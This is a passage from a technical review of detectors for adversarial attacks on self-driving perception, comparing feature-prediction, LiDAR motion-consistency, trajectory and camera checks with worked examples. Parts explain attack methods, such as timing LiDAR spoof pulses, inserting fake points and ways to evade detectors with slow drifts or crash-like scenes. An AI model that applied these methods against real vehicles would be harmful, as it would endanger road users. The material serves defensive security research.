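The model scores are the best of about a dozen settings, so they overstate the models' typical performance. Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues classify as a pixel predictor, reached 85.4% on the older benchmark, so the advantage of features over pixels is less clear than the first study suggested.

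Both V-JEPA models did slightly better with moving cameras than with fixed ones, so camera motion does not seem to explain the drop, although the scenes differed too. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory is the cause, because objects in the new videos stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA works on clips of three or four seconds. It also receives no information about actions, so on a car it would have no signal that the driver had begun to turn the wheel.

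### Does the encoder discard the trace of an attack?

*Latent Clarity* (2026), which uses V-JEPA 2 with stationary cameras, describes the loss of random detail as a benefit, since that detail has no bearing on the meaning of a scene. The same loss could hide an attack. Let x be the clean frame and x + δ the attacked one. If the past frames are clean, the prediction is the same in both cases, and the triangle inequality gives

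| e(x + δ) − e(x) | ≤ ‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖₁.

An attack can raise the prediction error by at most the distance it moves the features. If the encoder discards the perturbation δ, the error stays the same and no threshold can detect the attack.

Whether this happens depends on the attack. If an adversary computes a tiny perturbation against the car's object detector, and the attack detector uses a separate encoder, the perturbation may not affect that encoder's features. The boxes would then disappear while the feature error stayed flat. Sharing one encoder would help, because the object detector's output could then change only if the features changed. But that change might still be small compared with ordinary variation if the layers that predict the boxes are very sensitive to it.

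Computed perturbations can still fool an encoder that has learned to ignore leaves and film grain. Rathbun and colleagues showed this by perturbing one image so that its latent state nearly matched another's. Such a perturbation would cause a large prediction error in the features, at least until perturbed frames also entered the history used for prediction.

A printed patch is part of the physical scene and moves with the vehicle it is stuck to. Once it is in view, its appearance in the next frame is easy to predict, in pixels or in features, even though the object detector fails on it every time. The inconsistency is between the image and the list of detected objects, so a predictor that works only on images will miss it. An attack that recolours an object between frames breaks continuity, but colour was one of the properties on which V-JEPA showed no significant gain.

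Digitally erasing or inserting a whole car should cause the clearest rise in feature-prediction error, since vanishing and appearing objects were among V-JEPA's better results. A detector that averages the features over the whole frame could still miss the change, just as a small animal barely raises the average pixel error. V-JEPA's published physics tests include no attacks, so how much each attack would raise the feature error is unknown. A direct test would measure pixel and feature errors on the same clips and compare the rise under each attack with the spread in clean driving.

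### Feature error on driving data

Two 2026 studies used prediction errors from similar models to search driving data for interesting moments. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) looked for dashcam clips worth a human reviewer's time, such as clips of reckless driving. They kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed, hid half of each image and trained a small network to predict the average features of the full image. The score is this network's prediction error, although the network predicts features of the current image rather than a future one.

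They trained the model on clips from the nuScenes dataset, then tested it on a mix of routine nuScenes clips and review-worthy clips drawn mainly from two other datasets. Ranking the clips by prediction error gave an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for a random order. Average precision is higher when the review-worthy clips are nearer the top of the ranking. When all the clips came from nuScenes, the same model scored 0.29, against 0.24 for a random order. In the mixed test, the error had mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. It separated the datasets, which differ in cameras, resolution and colour, with an AUC of 0.965.

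The same problem can affect tests of attack detectors. If only the attacked clips have gone through extra software, such as another round of compression, a detector may score well by recognizing the compression. On the road, the same sensitivity could cause an alarm whenever a workshop replaces a camera.

*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranked 1,322 driving scenarios by prediction error. It counted 43.6% of them as complex because they involved things like unprotected turns, crosswalks or nearby pedestrians. The ranking had an average precision of 0.512, only slightly better than chance. Between 53% and 58% of the highest-ranked scenarios were complex, depending on the cut-off.

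These results are weak for finding complex traffic but mildly encouraging for attack detection, because a score that hardly responds to pedestrians and turns would cause fewer false alarms there. The score would also have to respond strongly to attacks. Neither study tested that, and a score that responds to almost nothing would produce the same figures.

The features contain more information than the prediction error captures. When Pavuluri and colleagues trained a simple classifier with labels on the same V-JEPA 2 features, its average precision within nuScenes was 0.50. Accident detection has also moved toward training with labels. *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models* (2025) starts from VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden pixels, and trains it further on DoTA's labelled accidents. On DADA-2000, a different set of accident videos, the largest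 version had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.717 to 0.746 for three specialized methods. Its AUC was 0.920 for accidents involving the dashcam's own car and 0.810 for the rest.

Such a classifier could run beside an attack detector and cancel its alarm when the large error comes from a real crash. An attacker could then try to suppress the alarm by making the fake scene look like a crash.

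## Motion prediction against fake objects in LiDAR

A LiDAR measures the distance to every point it records, so a detector can check directly whether an object has appeared in a place that was empty a moment earlier. Unlike the work on dashcam accidents, most of the tests below involved attacks, but the researchers added fake points to recorded scans in software rather than firing lasers at a moving car.

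### How injected points become a car

A reflection from eight metres away arrives about 53 nanoseconds after the sensor fires a laser pulse. If an attacker's pulse arrives at that moment, the sensor records a point eight metres away in the direction it was scanning. An attacker who relays the car's own pulse adds a delay, so the false points appear farther away than the attacker's device. To place points nearer than the device, as Shin and colleagues did in 2017, the attacker has to send a pulse early, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire.

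A few points can pass for a car because object detectors also have to recognize distant or half-hidden cars, which reflect few laser pulses. In a study by You and colleagues, the attacker could use up to 200 points and placed the fakes five to eight metres ahead, where they could make a car brake hard. The researchers inserted a fake car into 362 scans. The object detector PointPillars detected it in 353 of them, and another detector, SECOND, in 349.

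CARLO and Shadow-Catcher look for physical inconsistencies in a single scan. A real car blocks the laser, so the LiDAR records nothing directly behind it, whereas the road behind a fake one still reflects pulses. 3D-TC2, a later system by You et al., uses the preceding scans instead.

### Comparing boxes with a predicted grid

3D-TC2 checks each box from the object detector against a grid predicted by MotionNet, a motion-prediction network. MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans (about one second of driving) to label each grid cell "vehicle", "bike", "pedestrian", "other" or "background". 3D-TC2 flags an object if the most common cell label under its box differs from the detector's label.

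If each cell is 25 centimetres wide, a car's box might cover 126 cells. If MotionNet labels 105 of them "vehicle", it can mislabel many more before the system flags the car. A pedestrian's box might cover only nine cells. If MotionNet labels five of them "pedestrian" and four "background", one more mistake is enough for the system to flag a real person.

You et al. measured how well the boxes and the grid agreed without an attack. The labels matched in 81% to 86% of the cells under vehicle boxes, but in only 53% to 58% of those under pedestrian boxes. The team considered the pedestrian figure sufficient because it exceeds half. But that figure is an average over the cells of all pedestrians, while the system judges each box separately. If all nine cells match for one pedestrian and only one of nine matches for another, the average is 56%, yet the system flags the second pedestrian as a fake.

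For cyclists, between 1% and 10% of the cells matched. A majority rule would flag almost every real cyclist at that level of agreement.

The attack test used ten recorded drives from nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long. You et al. inserted one fake object at a time and left the preceding scans clean. They counted only the fakes that the object detector accepted, since the others produce no ghost object.

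| Fake object and object detector | Accepted as real, of 362 | Flagged by 3D-TC2 | Ghosts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PointPillars | 353 | 348 (98.6%) | 5 |
| Car, SECOND | 349 | 343 (98.3%) | 6 |
| Pedestrian, PointPillars | 325 | 185 (56.9%) | 140 |
| Pedestrian, SECOND | 158 | 75 (47.5%) | 83 |
| Cyclist, PointPillars | 341 | 324 (95.0%) | 17 |
| Cyclist, SECOND | 343 | 157 (45.8%) | 186 |

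The result for cars is strong, at least for a fake car that appears suddenly in one scan. For pedestrians, the detection rate alone is misleading. 3D-TC2 flagged a larger share of the fake pedestrians with PointPillars than with SECOND, but more fake pedestrians went undetected with PointPillars because it had accepted twice as many of them.

You et al. attribute the poor results to MotionNet, which classifies about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. MotionNet's errors explain false alarms better than missed fakes. A network that misses real pedestrians should predict even fewer "pedestrian" cells on an empty road, which would make a fake pedestrian easier to detect. The gap between 95% and 46% for cyclists is also hard to attribute to MotionNet, because its grid was the same in both tests. The difference more likely comes from the boxes that the two object detectors produced.

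The system takes about 24 milliseconds per scan, so a car could use its result before braking. Chengzeng You and colleagues recommend that the car prioritize avoiding a collision, because the check can miss fake objects and flag real ones. They also suggest using the check after an incident to search the recorded scans for fakes.

### One in five ordinary frames flagged

You and colleagues did not report how often 3D-TC2 flags a scan without an attack. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured this in *ADoPT*, where they compared 3D-TC2 with CARLO and with their own detector, also called ADoPT. Their dense attack used You and colleagues' set of fakes with up to 200 points, and their sparse attack used at most 64 points to imitate a car. The table gives percentages of frames.

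| Frames flagged | ADoPT | 3D-TC2, PointPillars | 3D-TC2, SECOND | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense test, no attack | 4.5 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 47.2 |
| Dense test, fake car | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 48.0 |
| Dense test, fake cyclist | 98.3 | 95.0 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| Dense test, fake pedestrian | 95.2 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Sparse test, no attack | 9.3 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 47.9 |
| Sparse test, fake car | 85.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 54.4 |

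3D-TC2 wrongly flagged about a fifth of the ordinary frames in the dense test. A frame is flagged if any object in it fails the check, so a small error rate per object becomes a larger one per frame. If the check wrongly failed 2% of real objects and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 18% of frames with ten real objects.

ADoPT's advantage is largest in detecting small objects and avoiding false alarms. It did slightly worse than 3D-TC2 on dense fake cars, and on sparse ones it beat the SECOND version of 3D-TC2 by only about one percentage point. The 3D-TC2 detection rates in the dense test match the figures from You and colleagues, which leave out fakes that the object detector ignored. ADoPT doesn't use an object detector, so its rates may cover a different set of fakes.

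CARLO's result is a reason for caution about all such comparisons, because a detector may do much worse on other data or when a competitor sets it up. The paper by You and colleagues cites a detection rate of 94.5% for CARLO, but in Cho and colleagues' test it flagged attacked and ordinary frames about equally often, which is hardly better than chance.

### Predicting where every point will move

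Cho and colleagues blame many of 3D-TC2's mistakes on its boxes, which often fit small or distant objects badly. ADoPT therefore compares the LiDAR points themselves. It first estimates the scene flow, the movement of each point from one scan to the next.

To do this, it fits a small neural network to each new pair of scans while the car is driving. Write p for a point in the earlier scan, f(p) for its estimated movement, p′ = p + f(p) for its predicted position, and q for a point in the later scan. The network minimizes L = L_chamfer + 2 L_coherence, where

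L_chamfer = Σ_p min_q ‖p′ − q‖² + Σ_q min_p ‖p′ − q‖²

L_coherence = (1/N²) Σ_{i,j} M_ij ‖f(p_i) − f(p_j)‖².

The Chamfer term measures the distance from each predicted point to the nearest observed point, and from each observed point to the nearest predicted point. The coherence term penalizes the network for moving neighbouring points in different directions. In this term, M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of points in clusters.

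Without the coherence term, a ghost could distort the prediction. The second sum in the Chamfer term includes the fake points, so the network can reduce its loss by moving some points from a real car onto the ghost. The ghost would then seem to have been present in earlier frames. The coherence term discourages this because the rest of the car's points would have to move with them. When Cho and colleagues used a density-based distance as the loss instead, detection of fake cyclists fell from 98.3% to 92.9%.

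ADoPT moves the points from the last ten scans forward in this way and combines them into one predicted scan. Estimating the flow separately for every pair of scans would take too long, so ADoPT also applies the latest flow to nearby points in the older scans.

ADoPT then mixes the predicted points with those from the new scan and groups them with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours. It discards every cluster that contains a predicted point. The remaining clusters contain only newly observed points, and ADoPT raises an alarm if its score for them exceeds 15.

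### Why the average distance hides a ghost

Cho and colleagues tried a simpler detector that skips the clustering and uses the Chamfer distance between the predicted scan and the new one as its error. The distance averaged 0.11 for ordinary frames and 0.13 for attacked ones, and it varied so much from road to road that no threshold separated the two groups. A density-based version of the distance averaged 0.47 for both. The cluster score averaged 4.31 for ordinary frames and 35.34 for attacked ones.

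An invented scan shows why the average barely moves. Suppose the scan has 30,000 genuine points, each 0.11 metres from its nearest predicted point, and an attacker adds 200 points that are two metres from any predicted point. The average distance becomes

(30,000 × 0.11 + 200 × 2) / 30,200 ≈ 0.12 metres.

The same rise in error could occur if the network predicted a hedge slightly worse than usual. ADoPT avoids this problem by clustering, which ignores errors spread thinly over the scene. The hedge's points still lie close to predicted ones, so ADoPT discards their clusters, while the 200 fake points form a cluster of their own.

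The clusters depend on two settings, the distance within which points count as neighbours and the minimum number of points in a cluster. For each attack, Cho and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best combination of detection and false alarms, and they report the rates for those settings. They used 17 points and a distance of 0.25 for dense fakes, and nine points and 0.75 for sparse ones. On the road, the type of attack wouldn't be known in advance. If a car ran the detector with both pairs of settings, and both reported false positive rates applied to its surroundings, it would wrongly flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of frames, depending on how much the two sets of false alarms overlapped.

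ADoPT is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds to process a scan. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 29 metres, so it would pass a ghost eight metres ahead long before the alarm. Cho and colleagues reduced the delay to 0.7 seconds by merging nearby points, but the car would still travel nearly ten metres in that time, and detection accuracy fell to roughly 87% of its original level.

Most of the attacks that ADoPT missed involved a fake object touching a real one. The fake points joined a cluster that contained predicted points, and ADoPT discarded the whole cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That seems right for a fake object that overlaps a vehicle ahead, but less so for one that makes a parked car seem to stick out into the lane.

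Cho et al. and You et al. inserted each ghost into only one scan, so neither test covers a ghost that persists and builds up a history. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes camera attacks whose false motion stays coherent over many frames. Cho et al. suggest deleting fake points as soon as ADoPT finds them, to keep them out of the history. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds and ten scans per second, about 20 more scans would arrive before the first deletion.

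### A pedestrian behind a van

A real pedestrian who comes into view from behind a van has no history in earlier scans, just like a fake object that has just appeared. Suppose a car drives at ten metres per second and its LiDAR completes ten scans per second. The front corner of a parked van is five metres ahead and two metres to the side. A woman stands at the kerb beyond it, ten metres ahead and just out of sight. By the next scan, the car has moved one metre, and its line of sight past the corner has shifted by half a metre where she stands, which is enough to uncover her whole body at once.

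MotionNet has never received any points from the pedestrian, so it has no basis for predicting one there. The object detector draws a box around her, but most of the cells beneath the box have another label, so 3D-TC2 flags her as a possible fake. ADoPT flags her too, because it finds a cluster of perhaps 50 new points with no predicted point among them.

ADoPT may do better if she walks out gradually. Suppose each new scan adds 12 points as more of her comes into view. Under the dense settings, the first 12 points are too few to form a cluster, so there is no alarm. The second scan has 24 points, but ADoPT has predicted the positions of the first 12, so it discards the cluster. Under the sparse settings, nine points are enough to form a cluster, so ADoPT would flag her in the first scan unless she was close enough to the van for their points to merge. The sparse settings therefore detect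 fake objects with fewer points, but they also flag more real people.

Cho and colleagues recognize that ADoPT must distinguish real objects that appear suddenly from fake ones, and they use past scans to do this. But past scans contain no points from a person who was hidden behind a van the whole time. Varying the number of past scans between two and 15 barely changed their results.

They also report no separate false positive rate for newly visible objects, and a low overall rate doesn't rule out a high rate for them. If a person or vehicle first came into view in 4% of scans, for example from behind a van, a detector that wrongly flagged all of those scans and no others would have a false positive rate of 4%, slightly lower than ADoPT's 4.5%.

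The place where an object first appears can help separate some of these cases. When a ghost appears on an open road, earlier laser pulses have passed through that space and reached the ground beyond, whereas the woman appears in a space that the van had hidden. A detector could keep a map of the areas that recent LiDAR scans showed to be empty, and raise an alarm only for objects that appear inside them. An attacker could respond by placing the ghost at the edge of the van. The single-scan checks might then help, because the woman, unlike the ghost, blocks the laser.

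The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Cho et al. suggest that removing fake objects immediately could improve the car's perception. For the woman at the kerb, this would mean deleting a correct detection just as she first becomes visible. You et al. advise avoiding the collision anyway, which is safer, but a car that brakes for every flagged object also brakes for fake ones, as the attacker intended.

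### Checking whether an object moves like its label

An attack detector can wait to see how an object moves before judging it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which does this for camera images. PercepGuard targets attacks that change an object's label, such as a patch that makes an object detector report a car as a person.

PercepGuard uses a recurrent network to classify an object from the sequence of boxes around it, rather than to predict its next position. The network receives only the position, height and width of each box. If its classification differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, an object labelled "person" is probably a car if its box is wide and stays in the middle of the picture while the vehicle carrying the camera drives at 60 kilometres per hour.

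The network can reach a decision from five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but their test videos had five frames per second, so the five frames covered about a second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames.

On BDD100K, a set of real driving videos, PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 5%. It detected more than 99% of attacks that made the system misclassify a car as a person when the attacker didn't know about PercepGuard. When attackers knew about it and also tried to change the shape of the bounding boxes, it detected between 86% and 99% of attacks, depending on the size of the patch. In simulated driving, where the network also received the car's speed and its speed relative to the object, PercepGuard detected 99% of such attacks even with the largest patch.

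Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on the road, which is rare in this field. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle, or projected images onto the vehicle, and filmed it with a dashcam from a second vehicle behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 successful attacks. It missed two in which the monitor showed pictures of people, because both vehicles were moving at about two miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

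These pictures of people and stop signs are close to ghost objects, and Man and colleagues suggest that PercepGuard could detect created objects more generally. This would work only if the ghost moved unlike a real object of its class. A stop sign that travels along the road is easy to reject, but a ghost pedestrian who stands still in the lane could produce the same sequence of boxes as a real one. However, PercepGuard would not raise an alarm about the woman behind the van merely because she had just appeared, although it could not usefully assess her for the first few frames.

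Its false positive rate isn't directly comparable with ADoPT's because it is measured per tracked object rather than per frame. With 20 objects in view and independent errors, a 5% rate per object would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The false positive rate rose to 17% when Man and colleagues trained the network on simulated driving and tested it on real videos.

Independent tests have been less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own defence. *FlyTrap* (2025) reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below its false positive rate, using an attack on camera-based target tracking that took such consistency checks into account.

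Later designs check more than an object's track. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs, and compares them with the object's label. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the objects in a scene together, including how they relate to one another over time.

### Testing a reported distance with the camera

If an attacker has altered only the LiDAR data, the camera can provide evidence of whether a reported obstacle is real. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the camera image changes as it should if the obstacle is there. It picks out keypoints, easily recognizable details such as corners, and predicts where each will appear in the next image as the car moves.

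PhyScout takes the keypoints inside a reported obstacle's box and assigns them the obstacle's reported distance. Suppose a fake obstacle is reported eight metres ahead, but the keypoints in its box belong to a kerb 40 metres away. If a keypoint 100 pixels from the centre of the image were eight metres away, it would move out to about 114 pixels when the car advanced one metre. Because it is 40 metres away, it moves only to about 103, and the difference of roughly 12 pixels shows that the reported distance is false.

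This check works better for the woman behind the van than a search for her past positions, because the keypoints on her body are at the reported distance. PhyScout still needs those keypoints in at least two successive images, and her own movement could also cause an error. If she walks across the road at 1.5 metres per second, she moves 15 centimetres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. At ten metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this shifts her by 15 pixels, which is more than the ghost's error. Xu and colleagues assume that objects move steadily over short periods, but this assumption helps only once the camera has recorded how she moves.

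PhyScout uses the opposite rule for hidden objects, which 3D-TC2 has no rule for. When a box disappears, PhyScout predicts where it should be and looks for the object's keypoints there. If they still match well, the object is probably still present and an attack has removed it from the list of detected objects. If a lorry has driven in front of the object, the keypoints should no longer match and no alarm should be raised.

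Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout in the CARLA simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system. They wrote the fake obstacle directly into Apollo's internal messages instead of simulating laser points. In the example they show, the prediction error rose above the threshold of 10 as soon as the obstacle appeared. PhyScout took about 55 milliseconds to detect the obstacle, while Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn a detection into a control command, so an alarm could arrive in time to stop the car from braking.

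They set the thresholds using five scenarios for each attack, choosing values between the largest normal error and the smallest error under attack. This guarantees perfect separation in those scenarios but gives little idea of the false positive rate elsewhere.

In PhyScout's physical test, a small ground vehicle drove indoors towards printed stop signs at one metre per second. Some signs carried a pattern that hid them from the object detector. PhyScout detected all the hidden signs and raised no false alarms on the ordinary ones. The signs stood still in full view of the camera, so the test did not include the sudden appearances that cause trouble for 3D-TC2 and ADoPT.

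## Forecast errors for pedestrians, lane changes and cut-ins

Once an object has been in view for a few seconds, a detector can check whether it moves as expected, as well as whether it appeared from nowhere. A motion forecaster uses road users' past tracks, usually with a lane map, to predict where they will be over the next few seconds. If an attacker steers a ghost object or shifts the reported position of a real car, the track may depart from the forecast. Real drivers and pedestrians also depart from forecasts, so the detector has to tolerate some error.

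The size of these ordinary forecast errors is well known because researchers compete to reduce them. Nearly all the results below come from traffic with no attacker, so they show the errors that an attack detector would have to treat as normal. Only one study deliberately altered tracks, and it changed recorded positions rather than sensor data.

### Average and final displacement error

Let p_i be a road user's observed position at step i, and p̂_i the forecast position. For a forecast of n steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

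ADE = (1/n) Σ_i ‖p̂_i − p_i‖

FDE = ‖p̂_n − p_n‖.

If a forecast is wrong by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 1.5 metres and its FDE is 3 metres.

Most forecasters output several possible tracks, often six, each with a probability. Leaderboards usually score only the track that turned out closest to the truth. If a forecaster gives a car a 60% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning left, and the car turns left, the straight-on forecast doesn't affect the score. Researchers sometimes call this an "oracle" score, because choosing the best forecast requires knowing the answer (Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues, 2021, *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*).

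The leaderboards score the nearest of six forecasts. A detector that compares the car's path with only the most probable forecast would measure a much larger error. It could use the nearest forecast too, but then a false track would also need to match only one of the six.

The scoring rule can make a large difference to the measured error of pedestrian forecasts. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that assumes each pedestrian will keep the speed and direction of their last recorded movement. Over 4.8 seconds, the model had an average error of 0.39 metres and a final error of 0.83 metres. The researchers then made 20 forecasts per pedestrian by turning the direction through random angles, with a standard deviation of 25°, and scored only the best. The errors fell to 0.28 and 0.56 metres.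 The random angles contained no information about where pedestrians were going, so the scoring rule alone reduced the final error by about a third.

### Current errors on Argoverse 2 and Waymo

Argoverse 2 is a set of 250,000 driving scenarios from six cities. The forecaster sees five seconds of each and predicts the next six. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, compared their new forecaster, MoCAR, with earlier ones on its test set. These are some of the results, in metres except for the last column:

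| Forecaster | FDE, one forecast | FDE, best of six | ADE, one forecast | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet (2023) | 4.30 | 1.29 | 1.69 | 16% |
| DeMo (2024) | 3.74 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 13% |
| DONUT (2025) | 4.06 | 1.16 | 1.66 | 14% |
| MoCAR (2026) | 4.08 | 1.17 | 1.61 | 13% |

When MoCAR is limited to one forecast, its final error is about 3.5 times as large as when it can make several. Single forecasts have also improved slowly. MoCAR's are only 5% better than those QCNet made three years earlier.

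*HiMAP* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of cases in which even the nearest forecast ends more than two metres from the true position. It can be read as a false positive rate. A detector that used MoCAR's nearest forecast and a limit of two metres, roughly the width of a car, would wrongly flag 13% of the tracks in this test.

Forecast errors grow on unfamiliar data. Xu's team ran forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 on the older Argoverse 1 without retraining. MoCAR's single forecast had a final error of 5.14 metres after three seconds, larger than its six-second error on Argoverse 2. The other three forecasters had errors of 5.05 to 5.70 metres. Some of the increase may come from poorer input, since Argoverse 1 provides only two seconds of history and the researchers had to derive speeds and headings from positions. A car with a new sensor or tracker could have the same problem.

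*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports an average error of 0.53 metres and a final error of 1.08 metres on the 2024 Waymo Open Motion Dataset benchmark, again for the best of six forecasts. The forecasts extend eight seconds ahead, but *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Waymo's leaderboard averages the results at three, five and eight seconds. The final error at eight seconds is therefore probably larger than 1.08 metres.

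Waymo's recorded tracks may also be cleaner than those a detector would receive on the road. They come from the car's perception system and from offboard processing, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). Offboard software can correct a track using later frames, which a live detector doesn't have.

### Turns, buses and pedestrians

Averages over a whole benchmark hide larger errors on the manoeuvres that matter most for false alarms. On the Argoverse 2 validation set, 3,007 road users, about 12% of the total, changed direction by at least 45°. MoCAR's best-of-six final error was 1.99 metres for these road users and 1.07 metres for the others. It missed by more than two metres in 28% of the turns and 12% of the other cases. QCNet did worse on the turns, with a final error of 2.37 metres, but was nearly as good as MoCAR on the other cases.

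Buses are somewhat harder to forecast than the average road user. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) reports a single-forecast score of 4.84 for buses on Argoverse 2, compared with 4.59 overall. These are Brier scores, which *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines as the final error plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the forecaster's highest predicted probability. The penalty can't exceed 1, so the final error for buses was at least 3.84 metres. Some of the small gap between buses and other road users may come from lower confidence rather than less accurate positions.

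Forecast errors in metres are smaller for pedestrians because they move slowly. At 1.3 metres per second, a pedestrian covers about 6.2 metres in 4.8 seconds, so the final error of 0.83 metres that Schöller reports is about 13% of the distance walked. An error threshold in metres that suits cars would therefore be far too loose for pedestrians.

Schöller and colleagues found that the constant-velocity forecast was more accurate than any of the neural networks they scored on a single forecast. The best of these networks had a final error of 0.91 metres. When the researchers retrained it to depend less on the layout of each scene, its error was 0.86 metres with the full track and 0.84 metres with only the last movement. Adding the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours also failed to reduce the error. In one example, the largest error came from a pedestrian's sudden sharp turn,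 which Schöller and colleagues consider impossible to predict from the track.

Later networks improved on these results. Trajectron++ reached a best-of-several final error of 0.41 metres on the same pedestrian recordings, compared with 0.56 metres for the 20 random directions. Knowing where people tend to change direction also helps with longer forecasts. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), a model of these points had the correct destination among its predictions 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity. But this measure doesn't penalize a forecast for including too many destinations.

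### The rare cases

Makansi's team studied the cases that forecasters get most wrong. They ranked recorded tracks by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that in effect extends the current motion smoothly. The filter predicted most tracks well. The hardest 1% included cases such as a vehicle changing direction or a pedestrian avoiding a group standing in the way.

On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had a final position error of 0.39 metres after three seconds, counting only the best of its several predictions. On the hardest 1% of cases, the error was 1.21 metres. A forecaster that used the car's own camera view had about five times its usual error on the hardest 1% of cases.

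Makansi and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. The network gave hard cases almost the same internal features as easy ones that resembled them, and then made the prediction that suited the easy ones. They added a term to the training loss that moved hard cases closer together in feature space. With their improved version of Trajectron++, this reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases from 1.02 to 0.85 metres without increasing the average error. But their method still failed when a pedestrian suddenly stopped and turned back.

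A detector would often encounter the hardest 1% of forecasts. A car that tracks 20 road users and makes ten forecasts a second for each makes 200 forecasts a second, and on average two of them would be that hard, although in practice they would come in bursts. The recordings also contain no fatal collisions, so they leave out some of the largest errors that real traffic can produce.

### How far ahead to forecast

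An unforeseen acceleration a moves a car ½at² from its predicted position after t seconds, so the error grows with the square of the forecast horizon. The table compares two ordinary manoeuvres with two invented attacks. Each value is the displacement in metres from a forecast made just before the change.

| Unforeseen change | After 0.1 s | After 0.5 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerates or brakes at 3 m/s² | 0.015 | 0.375 | 13.5 |
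| Car moves 3.5 m sideways in a four-second lane change | 0.005 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| Attacker makes a track jump by 2 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker makes a track drift at 0.3 m/s | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

At a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the jump causes more than 100 times the error of hard braking, so a detector could easily separate them, but at three seconds the jump causes a smaller error than either manoeuvre.

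The slow drift is hard to detect at every horizon. After 0.1 seconds, it has moved the track by three centimetres, which measurement noise would probably hide. After three seconds, the displacement is large enough to measure but less than a third of that from a lane change. By then, the drift will also be in the forecaster's input and the forecaster will have begun to extrapolate it, so newer forecasts will have smaller errors.

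A pedestrian who goes from standing still to 1.5 metres per second in half a second accelerates at 3 m/s², the same rate as the car. The error after half a second is therefore also 0.375 metres, but after three seconds it is only about 4.1 metres.

Measurement noise limits how short a useful forecast horizon can be. If a forecaster estimates speed from the last two positions, and each measured position has an independent error of about five centimetres, the typical error one step later is about 12 centimetres. That is eight times the displacement that hard braking causes in 0.1 seconds. Filtering the track reduces the noise but also makes the forecaster slower to respond to a real change.

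Long horizons also delay the first check on a newly visible road user. If a pedestrian came out from behind a van one second ago, the detector has no forecast from three seconds ago to compare with her position. If the forecaster also needs five seconds of history, as on Argoverse 2, the first full three-second comparison comes eight seconds after she appeared.

A detector could check predictions over several horizons at once, for example 0.1 seconds for jumps and three seconds for drifts. The short horizon could have a strict error limit, but the limit for the long one would still have to allow for braking and lane changes.

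### Scoring a cut-in

A detector can allow for uncertain situations by dividing the error by the forecast's standard deviation, as AWARE does for a robot's state, but a single standard deviation is not enough for a cut-in.

In an invented example, a car is driving in the next lane. The forecaster gives it a 90% chance of staying there, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres around its current sideways position, and a 10% chance of cutting in, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres around a position 3.5 metres to the side. Let y be the car's sideways position two seconds later. Its likelihood under both manoeuvres is

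p(y) = 0.9 N(y; 0, 0.3²) + 0.1 N(y; 3.5, 0.6²),

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. The detector can use −ln p(y) as its score, so an unlikely position scores high. The table compares this with two simpler scores. One divides the distance from the most probable position by 0.3 metres. The other replaces the two manoeuvres with a single bell curve that has the same overall mean and variance. The last column uses the likelihood again, but with both standard deviations increased to two metres.

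| Observed position | Error divided by 0.3 m | Single bell curve | Likelihood score | Likelihood score, broad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m, stays in lane | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 m, between lanes | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 3.2 m, cuts in | 10.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 7.0 m, jumps two lanes | 23.3 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 5.4 |

Dividing the error by 0.3 metres makes the cut-in look extreme, because the most probable manoeuvre was staying in the lane. The single bell curve gives the cut-in a lower score, but it gives an even lower score to a car between the lanes, where the forecast put little probability.

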